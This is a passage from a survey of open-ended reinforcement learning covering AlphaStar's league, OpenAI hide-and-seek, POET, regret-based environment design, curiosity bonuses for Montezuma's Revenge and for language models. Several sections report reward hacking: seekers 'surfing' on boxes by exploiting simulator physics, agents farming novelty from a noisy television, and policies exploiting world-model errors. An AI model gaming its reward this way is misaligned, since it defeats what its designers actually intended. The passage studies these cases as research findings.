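After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public server, with limits on its speed and its view of the map. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Because it played anonymously, opponents could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings therefore do not directly measure how exploitable it was. Tests of exploitability did expose weaknesses in KataGo.

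The team also trained smaller versions on one map, with one race and no exploiters, to compare ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

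Plain self-play produced nearly the best rating but by far the most forgetting. Playing only past versions reduced forgetting but produced a lower rating, while mixing the two gave a high rating with little forgetting. Adding main exploiters then raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters made a larger difference to the whole league's performance against other leagues, raising its score from 6% to 62%.

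Human data mattered even more. Without any, the rating was 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot. Starting from the imitation policy raised the rating to 1,020, adding a penalty for departing from that policy raised it to 1,400, and adding human build orders raised it to 1,540. More training might have closed some of the gap, but DeepMind saw "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, even with a full league.

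In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, so the raw counts overstate the contrast. But newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, as they would in a transitive game. StarCraft still allowed cycles, but nearly all of those in the league involved exploiters, which the main agents could learn from.

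### Cycles in later systems

A varied set of teachers does not always help. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game with hidden information by copying several teachers into one network and then running league self-play. One agent copied six different teachers (five learning algorithms and a rule-based bot), and before self-play it was weaker than the best of those teachers. After self-play, agents that had copied six versions of a single algorithm beat those that had copied the six different teachers.

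Language models that write their own problems can cycle through the same kinds of task. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes training in which a diversity rule compares new questions only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can satisfy the rule while returning to kinds of question it used several rounds earlier. This resembles forgetting in self-play, and the remedy is similar, since the system has to keep a record of more than its latest round. But the correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on the opponent, so these models need not have the cycles of winning and losing that made StarCraft hard.

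Populations may help language models for another reason. Chen and colleagues describe methods in which groups of models develop together and evaluate one another, so that no model has to calibrate its training against itself alone. *PopuLoRA* (2026) uses this approach for self-play on reasoning. But if all the models start from the same base, they may share the same mistakes, as KataGo's two copies did.

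### How open-ended was it?

DeepMind describes AlphaStar as a case of open-ended learning, and some evidence supports this. The league kept producing opponents that nobody had designed, and the agents were still improving late in the run, rising from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days to the top 0.15% after 44. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called the resulting play "unimaginably unusual".

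But people chose almost everything else, including the game, the three roles, the matchmaking formula and the human games that every agent first trained on. The reward combined the result of each game with bonuses and penalties tied to human play, which limited, by design, how far the agents could stray from familiar strategies. The agents changed their tasks only by becoming new opponents for one another, and they could not change the reward.

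The spinning top also suggests that if the variety of good strategies shrinks as skill rises, even a league that works perfectly will eventually reach the few strongest strategies and find nothing new. AlphaStar was probably far from that point, since StarCraft is an enormous game and professionals could still see weaknesses in its play. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, AlphaStar was at most finitely open-ended, because its league could supply new opponents but not new games.

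## Hide-and-seek and POET: challenges created by other learners

AlphaStar's league produced new opponents, but every game took place on maps that people had designed. In 2019 two research teams let the environment change as well. OpenAI built a game of hide-and-seek in which the players rearrange the arena, and Uber AI Labs built POET, a program that generates obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them.

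### Six strategies in a physics simulator

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent can move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. After that, each hider gets +1 per step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying far outside the arena. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

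All the agents used copies of one policy and trained by self-play. Six strategies appeared one after another. The game counts are approximate, and the last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million |
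| Pushing a ramp to the fort and climbing in | Seekers | 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building the fort | Hiders | 458 million |

After another 270 million games, the seekers learned a fifth strategy, although the researchers had expected the fourth to be the last. The seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, and any box it is holding moves with it.

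Box surfing is a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend, without tampering with the reward process. Hiders also learned to flee the arena, using boxes as shields. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had hoped. Such tricks are harmless and even interesting in a game, but a robot that learned to surf on boxes in simulation could not use that skill outside it.

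No seventh strategy appeared, even though teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box and ramp. Baker and colleagues call the range of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that it extends beyond these six. The likely reason is that once everything is locked, the seekers have no tool for getting over a wall.

Even the appearance of all six strategies depended on the setup. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number of players and the starting positions, only two stages appeared. Training also failed to reach the fourth stage when each update used a quarter as much experience as usual.

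### What the players learned

For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents that had no opponents and received a curiosity reward for reaching rarely visited states. The agents moved boxes a lot when a state included only the boxes' positions on the floor. They moved them much less when it also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, presumably because almost any small movement then counted as new. OpenAI describes the curious agents' handling of objects as seemingly undirected, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

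Competition therefore led the agents to useful objects without anyone specifying which ones mattered. However, the numerical comparison covered only how far agents and boxes moved, which is a poor measure of skill.

The researchers also trained the agents further on five new tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than curious agents and untrained agents on three of them: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked spots. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than curious agents at counting boxes that had moved behind a wall. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained agents, even though they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games.

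Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the object-handling tasks as agents from the last stage. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are too entangled to reuse easily. Whatever the cause, the six strategies look more like solutions to one game than signs of a growing general ability to use tools.

### POET: inventing the terrain

Agents in hide-and-seek stopped finding new strategies because the objects and rules stayed the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) made the environment itself evolve in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Their agents are two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. A short list of numbers sets each course's features, including the range of gap widths, the range of stump heights and the roughness of the ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course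 by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, and builds up a population of 20 active courses, each paired with its own agent. It repeats three operations:

1. **Mutation.** When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change some of its numbers. The new course enters the population only if the agent it starts with scores between 50 and 300, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy. POET gives priority to courses unlike those it has already produced, and retires the oldest ones when the population is full.
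2. **Training.** Each agent trains on its own course. The training algorithm, called evolution strategies, tries many random variations of the agent's parameters and moves towards those that score well.
3. **Transfer.** POET regularly tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy replaces the resident.

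The score test in the first operation is a *data gate*, a filter that decides which self-generated tasks may enter the training pool.

The researchers tested whether POET's process was necessary by training new agents directly on courses that POET had generated and solved, with the same learning algorithm that POET used. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the pass mark of 230. The agents walked up to a difficult obstacle and stood still until time ran out. Standing still avoided the penalty for falling, so an agent had to get much better at crossing obstacles before trying to cross them would raise its score.

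The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum, which started agents on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles more like those of each target course. With as much computation as POET had used on the same course, this often worked for the easiest of three classes of course, but not for the two harder ones.

POET's success on the hardest class of courses seems to depend on transfer, since it solved none of them when the researchers switched transfer off. Transfer can also take an agent through training that a curriculum designer would be unlikely to choose. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where its score reached 349. With the same amount of training, the croucher reached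 only 309.

These comparisons favour POET because it had already solved all the target courses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

### When the terrain runs out

The original POET could eventually reach its maximum gap width and stump height, and it had only a few kinds of obstacle to combine. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can keep getting more detailed.

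The researchers also needed a new way to tell whether a course was novel, since they could no longer compare lists of obstacle sizes. Enhanced POET ranks all its past and present agents by their scores on each course and compares the rankings. A course that looks different but ranks the agents in the same order does not count as novel. However, an agent that walks with one leg raised might come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge.

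The researchers measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that an agent later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost steadily until the run ended at 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000.

The new terrain encoding probably explains most of this difference. With the old encoding, the new novelty measure produced courses of the same variety and difficulty as before and used 82% more computation. An improved transfer test also left variety and difficulty unchanged, but it reduced computation by a fifth.

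The late slowdown in Enhanced POET had a different cause. Harder courses took longer to learn, even with 750 processor cores running for 12 days. More computing power would therefore have helped Enhanced POET, but it would not have given the hide-and-seek agents a seventh strategy. Even Enhanced POET should eventually run out of terrain that its walker's body can cross.

### Regret and unsolvable tasks

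POET's score limits of 50 and 300 suit one walking game, and someone would have to choose new ones for another domain. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED that adjusts difficulty automatically. It is a form of asymmetric self-play with an extra agent. A proposer builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles. The solver attempts the maze, and so does a second agent, the antagonist, which is on the proposer's side. The proposer's reward is the solver's *regret*:

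Regret(E) = U(antagonist, E) − U(solver, E)

U is the total reward that an agent earns in environment E. The proposer and the antagonist learn to increase regret, and the solver learns to reduce it. Strictly, regret compares the solver with the best possible policy, but that policy is unknown, so the antagonist stands in for it.

Suppose the proposer can build three mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist earns | Solver earns | Proposer's reward for difficulty alone | Proposer's reward for regret |
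|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A proposer rewarded for difficulty alone walls in the goal, and the solver learns nothing. If the reward is regret instead, walling in the goal earns nothing, because the antagonist can't reach it either. The proposer does best with a corridor that is hard for the solver but that the antagonist can get through. If agents also earn more for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores higher in easier mazes, so the proposer should look for the easiest maze that the solver still fails. Once the solver masters that maze, the regret disappears and the proposer has to find a harder one.

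Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three agents reach an equilibrium in which the proposer and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the solver minimizes its worst-case regret. However, training several agents together does not always reach an equilibrium. On two difficult human-designed mazes, PAIRED's solver succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Solvers trained against a difficulty-seeking proposer succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes never succeeded.

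Regret can also mislead the proposer. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for each version of the maze goes straight to the correct door, but a solver that can't tell the versions apart will sometimes choose wrongly, however long it trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that a proposer can get stuck proposing environments like this, where regret is high but the solver cannot reduce it. The solver then stagnates even though it could still learn from other environments. In their experiments, solvers trained with a refined method kept learning where those trained with ordinary regret stalled.

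Estimating regret is also difficult. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), common estimates favour environments that the solver already completes often. *No Regrets* (2024) instead selects environments that the solver completes sometimes but not always. A common score for this is *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. It is 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds a tenth of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The training signal in GRPO is also largest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

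Learnability rules out unsolvable tasks without needing an antagonist. But it also rules out learnable tasks that the solver has never completed, and it gives the maximum score to a task decided by a coin toss. The second problem resembles the one Schmidhuber found with noise.

### XLand: a much larger space of tasks

Choosing tasks well helps only while the environment still contains useful tasks. DeepMind's XLand therefore began with a vast space of simulated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. The resulting agents could handle a wide range of tasks they had not trained on, and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were also impossible for humans.

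*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, trained in a second version of XLand with added "production rules", which change how objects behave, for instance by making two objects turn into a third when they touch. An agent gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can experiment in the first trial and use what it learned in the next. Even so, Hughes and colleagues use AdA as their example of a system that is only finitely open-ended. Momennejad and Raileanu object that POET and XLand both teach agents to handle variation within one family of environments, not to transfer abilities between fundamentally different ones.

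### Environments made by language models and world models

Until recently, researchers had to write a new generator by hand to add new kinds of environments. Language models can now write environments as code, and world models can generate interactive scenes directly.

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) measured how much generated variety helps. It trained a robot-control model on different numbers of generated scenes and tested it on 50 others:

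| Training scenes | Success on training scenes (%) | Success on unseen scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 |
| 1 | 94.3 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 72.4 |
| 25 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The computing budget was fixed, so more scenes meant less practice on each one. Success on the training scenes fell, but the gap in success between training and unseen scenes shrank from 41 percentage points to 7. Training on three scenes from an existing benchmark gave only 36.5% success on the unseen scenes, though this comparison favors the generated scenes because the test scenes were also generated.

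Other systems adapt the environments during training. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds three-dimensional scenes and receives the learner's results after each round. It raises the difficulty where success has levelled off and lowers it where the learner is stuck. Learners trained this way did better than those trained in fixed environments. The coding agent's parameters never change, so it adapts only through the information in its prompt.

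*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) applies an idea like POET's mutations to language models that work in a command line. Each generation of environments is harder than the last, although the method does not build them around the model being trained. The model trains along lineages from easier to harder environments. Two Qwen models trained this way outperformed models whose environments developed alongside them, which suggests that a generator need not always track its learner closely.

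World models could widen the range further. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates photorealistic worlds from text and images, and users can explore and change them in real time. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced its release to subscribers in November 2026. Google DeepMind has already trained agents in worlds from an earlier version, Genie 3. In *SIMA 2* (2025), one Gemini model sets tasks for an agent in a virtual world, another scores its attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience. In *SPADE* (2026), a single policy both writes the environments and trains in them.

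These systems are much less limited than POET was by its encoding, but they can make the reward less reliable. POET's simulator calculates exactly how far a walker has moved, whereas SIMA 2 relies on a model to judge whether the agent succeeded. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) recommends combining generated worlds, for variety, with programmed environments, where results are easier to verify.

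A policy can also exploit errors in a learned world model, much as the seekers exploited the physics of their boxes. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) provides a way to check for this. It trains a policy inside a learned world model, using a learned reward model to score it, and then tests it in the original simulator, where tricks that depend on the world model's errors should fail.

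## Montezuma's Revenge: rewarding an agent for novelty

Hide-and-seek and POET kept agents learning by giving them new challenges. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, the challenge stays the same, but rewards are so rare that an agent has almost nothing to learn from. The player explores an underground pyramid full of traps and may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random reaches the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million.

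A curiosity reward gives the agent something to learn from in between. At each step, the agent trains on

r = e + i

where e is the game's own reward, usually zero, and i is a bonus for novelty. People choose the formula for the bonus, but its value depends on what the agent has already experienced.

### Measuring novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If n is the number of visits so far, the bonus is 1/√n or 1/n:

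| Visit | Bonus of 1/√n | Bonus of 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 4th | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25th | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100th | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With the first formula, an agent on its 100th visit to a room gets a tenth of the reward it would get in a new room. The agent moves on sooner with the second formula, which gives a total reward of about 5.2 over 100 visits, compared with 18.6 for the first.

In an Atari game, however, a state is an image of the screen, and almost every image is unique, so most counts would stay at 1. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced *pseudo-counts*, which instead estimate how common similar images have been. An agent using them averaged 3,700 points in Montezuma's Revenge, below the human average of 4,753.

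Prediction error offers another measure, since a model usually predicts familiar events better than unfamiliar ones. But an agent that had to predict every pixel would stay curious about irrelevant details. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which the agent can neither predict nor affect. Their method trains a network to look at two successive screens and work out which action the agent took between them. To do this, the network turns each screen s into a short list of features φ(s), which has to include what the agent's actions change but can leave out the leaves. A second network uses the current features and the action to predict the features of the next screen, s′. The bonus is the squared error of this prediction, φ̂(s′), scaled by a constant η:

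i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error. With Pathak's features, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, knocking out bricks creates ever more complicated patterns, while running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent learns to score and to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest this works because game designers put new things where they want players to go. In some games, though, the agents did worse than random play. In the hide-and-seek arena, curiosity led agents to move boxes around without building anything.

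*Random network distillation* (RND) uses a prediction problem that has nothing to do with the game. One network, the target, has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent has seen to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers the predictor is trained to match are arbitrary, but it tends to get them right only for screens similar to those it has trained on, so its error works much like a visit count. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and found that the more examples of a digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

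RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, averaged 2,497 without a novelty bonus. RND was the first method to beat the human average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even with no reward from the game, RND agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

An agent's expected curiosity rewards included those it could earn after "game over", so by dying it lost only the time spent replaying familiar rooms. Its expected game points stopped at "game over", because otherwise the agent might have learned to collect an easy reward, die on purpose and repeat.

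### The noisy television

Prediction error measures novelty only if it falls with practice. Suppose that pressing a button switches a television to one of eight channels at random, and the agent's reward is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the channel that appeared. A perfect predictor would give each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press would still give a reward of ln 8, or about 2.08. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen the channel, would fall to 0.1 once it had seen each channel 100 times. But if the television shows static, every image is new, so a bonus based on counting individual images doesn't fall either.

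Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but with a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training.

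Pathak's features did not prevent this. They can filter out noise that the agent cannot influence, but here the agent changes the channel with the remote control. It can therefore produce reward for itself without learning anything, which is a form of reward hacking. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that methods using visit counts have reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but that counting is impractical when there are too many distinct states.

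Montezuma's Revenge has its own version of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent keeps earning a bonus from randomness it cannot predict. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of button presses, researchers often use *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the error never went away. The agent averaged 400 points, less than a sixth of PPO's score with no bonus.

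RND avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current screen. Once both rooms are familiar, the predictor has low error whichever one appears. But a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the error high.

### Fading bonuses and lost frontiers

A bonus that does shrink with experience causes other problems. The scores of RND agents trained without the game's reward rose when they first used a new object but did not stay high, because using it again soon earned no bonus. Agents trained with the game's reward often ended up jumping back and forth over a moving skull once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suspect that such dangerous moments still seemed novel because the agents had rarely experienced them.

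The first level also requires planning that the bonus does not encourage. It has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate points for opening them. RND agents rarely did this, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argue that curious agents also lose track of places they have already reached, a problem they call *detachment*. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then wanders by chance into the eastern one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze would still earn a bonus, but the path there no longer does, and the network has probably forgotten the way.

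An agent that knows the way back to a place it has already reached can still fail to get there, because it usually explores by taking random actions along the way. This problem is called *derailment*. If a route takes 100 precise steps, and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a wrong action, the agent completes the route on only 0.6% of attempts.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by separating the return from the exploration. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, along with the actions that led there, and repeats four steps:

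1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in the simplest version by taking random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with any better routes to known ones.

The first version shrinks each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image and treats screens with identical images as the same place. In a simulator, the program can return to a place by reloading a saved game. But a sequence of actions that worked once may fail when the game is unpredictable, so a second phase trains a network to reproduce the best routes reliably under sticky actions.

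Reloading gives Go-Explore an advantage over RND, which has to play back to a place each time. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues therefore tested a version that trains a policy to return to the chosen place. It averaged 97,728 points, so reloading does not explain all of Go-Explore's success. However, this version distinguished places by room, position, level and keys, information that RND did not have.

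They also compared Go-Explore with a visit-count bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, using the same definition of a place for both methods. The count-based agent never received the task's reward, even with 50 times more experience than Go-Explore had. This is good evidence that a novelty bonus is not enough if the agent cannot get back to where it left off. Go-Explore uses novelty mainly to set the agent's tasks, by choosing where each attempt starts, rather than to reward the agent.

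Agent57, a DeepMind system, kept novelty as a reward but adjusted its importance during training. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, define the bonus as

i = i_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, i_episode, measures novelty within the current game. The second, α, uses RND to measure novelty over all of training. Because α cannot reduce the multiplier below 1, the agent still earns a bonus for exploring each new game after the rooms have become familiar. The total reward is e + βi. Agent57 trains 32 policies, which differ in β and in how far ahead they value rewards, and gives more practice to those that have recently scored best in the game.

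Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it played under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. It also needed a lot of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its score in the game Alien as about 3,100 after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion frames, or more than 47 years of play.

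| Method in Montezuma's Revenge | Date | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,700 |
| Next-screen prediction error | October 2018 | 400 |
| RND | October 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | January 2019 | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | January 2019 | 666,474 |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | Above the human average |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, no reloading | April 2020 | 97,728 |
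| Go-Explore with game knowledge | April 2020 | 1,731,645 |

The last score exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million. The "game knowledge" came from hand-written detectors that gave the exploration phase features such as the agent's room and position, so those results are less general than the others.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy for noise was to reward an agent for *learning progress*, meaning a fall in its prediction error. One way to write this is

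i = log p_new(s′) − log p_old(s′)

where p_old is the probability that the agent's world model gave to the observation s′ beforehand, and p_new is the probability it gives after training on that observation. For the television with eight channels, a good model gives each channel 1/8 both before and after, so the agent earns nothing. Suppose instead that a button always opens a door, and one observation raises the model's probability for this from 0.25 to 0.5. The agent earns ln 2, or about 0.69. By the time the probability is rising from 0.98 to 0.99, it earns only 0.01.

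The improvement is hard to measure. The agent has to train its model on each new observation and evaluate it before and after, which takes a lot of computation with a large network. The changes may also be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in training. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as it acts. WorldLLM did best when it was rewarded for plain prediction error. Rewarding it for learning progress worked less well because the progress was hard to estimate.

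### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model training on mathematics problems may also stop exploring too early and settle on a few ways of answering, a failure known as *entropy collapse*. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to counter this with visit counts. They converted each solution into a vector of numbers and grouped similar vectors, much as Go-Explore groups similar screens. Most solutions fell into the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts were a poor measure of whether a line of reasoning was new.

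CDE (Curiosity-Driven Exploration) instead rewards the model for answers that it considered unlikely. For an answer of T tokens, o₁ to o_T, to a question q, the model's surprise is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token. The reward for training becomes

r̃ = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the verifier's reward, α scales the surprise, and ω sets the weight of the bonus. Without a cap, a model could get a large bonus by writing improbable nonsense. The cap, |r|/κ, limits the bonus to a fraction of the verifier's reward, so a wrong answer cannot get a net positive reward just by being improbable.

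Suppose a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4:

| Answer | Surprise B | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, expected | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct, surprising | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, expected | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, surprising | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The model gains most from unexpected successes and loses most from confident mistakes, whereas a confidence reward would favour the expected answer in both cases. In GRPO, a group in which every answer is wrong normally provides no signal, but the bonus can make the rewards differ. The update then favours the more surprising wrong answers, whether or not they are closer to being right.

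CDE's second bonus is for PPO, which trains a *critic* to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. CDE gives the critic several output heads and trains each on a different random sample of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their K predictions:

B = std(V₁, …, V_K)

The heads tend to agree about familiar kinds of answer and disagree about unfamiliar ones. CDE uses this disagreement as a bonus, capped in the same way, as a fraction of the advantage. Dai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with a linear environment, the disagreement is a consistent estimate of a count-based bonus. In their experiments, the disagreement shrank steadily during training.

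They tested both bonuses on Qwen3-4B-Base, using four sets of mathematics problems. The surprise bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%, and a critic with 16 heads raised PPO's from 46.5% to 48.6%. With GRPO, the surprise bonus also raised the chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem in at least one of 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%, which suggests that it broadened the model's search. But the AIME has only 30 problems, and all the results come from one small model.

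The surprise bonus also worked best when it was used early in training and then removed. Keeping it at full strength throughout left GRPO's average at 48.2%. In Atari, novelty bonuses shrink as the agent explores, but here the researchers had to schedule the bonus's removal themselves.

Gains of this size can also occur without a curiosity reward. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained models on their own unchecked answers, treating every answer as equally good, and then introduced ordinary rewards. Six models reached average scores 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points higher than when they trained with rewards throughout. The researchers reported the best average score from each run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

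### Varied answers and investigation

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that CDE's surprise bonus should not be called curiosity, because it measures how unusual the model's output is. A model's uncertainty about how to phrase an answer need not reflect uncertainty about the world. They make a similar objection to agents that explore by sampling at a higher temperature, making many attempts or searching through a tree of possible answers. These methods can find better answers, but they do not improve the agent's predictions about its environment.

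Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that only samples might think of many hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next one. They therefore require a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions based on what it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

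The objection applies well to CDE's surprise bonus but less well to its critic. The critic predicts the verifier's response, learns from the results, and gives a larger bonus where its predictions are uncertain. It still doesn't meet their definition, which requires learning during an attempt, because it improves between attempts. But that definition may be too narrow. Taken strictly, it would also exclude RND, because RND predicts the output of a random network rather than how the game responds. Yet RND often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

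An agent might learn during an attempt through *in-context learning*, where a model's predictions improve as it reads more observations, without any change to its parameters. Measuring learning progress this way could take much less computation. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) examined whether a frozen model's predictions could be used to measure how much each observation teaches an agent about the rules of its environment, a quantity called *information gain*. They proved that the expected value of −log p is the information gain plus the environment's irreducible randomness, which causes the noisy-television problem.

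Their alternative measures how much an observation helps the model predict everything that comes later:

i = Σ [log p(later observation | full history) − log p(later observation | history with s hidden)]

The sum covers all observations after s. A random channel change does not help predict later changes, so it earns no reward on average. But in most games, the current observation also shows where the player is, which helps predict the next screen even if the agent has learned nothing new about the rules, so the reward overstates what the agent has learned. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that, for environments in general, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can measure information gain without bias.

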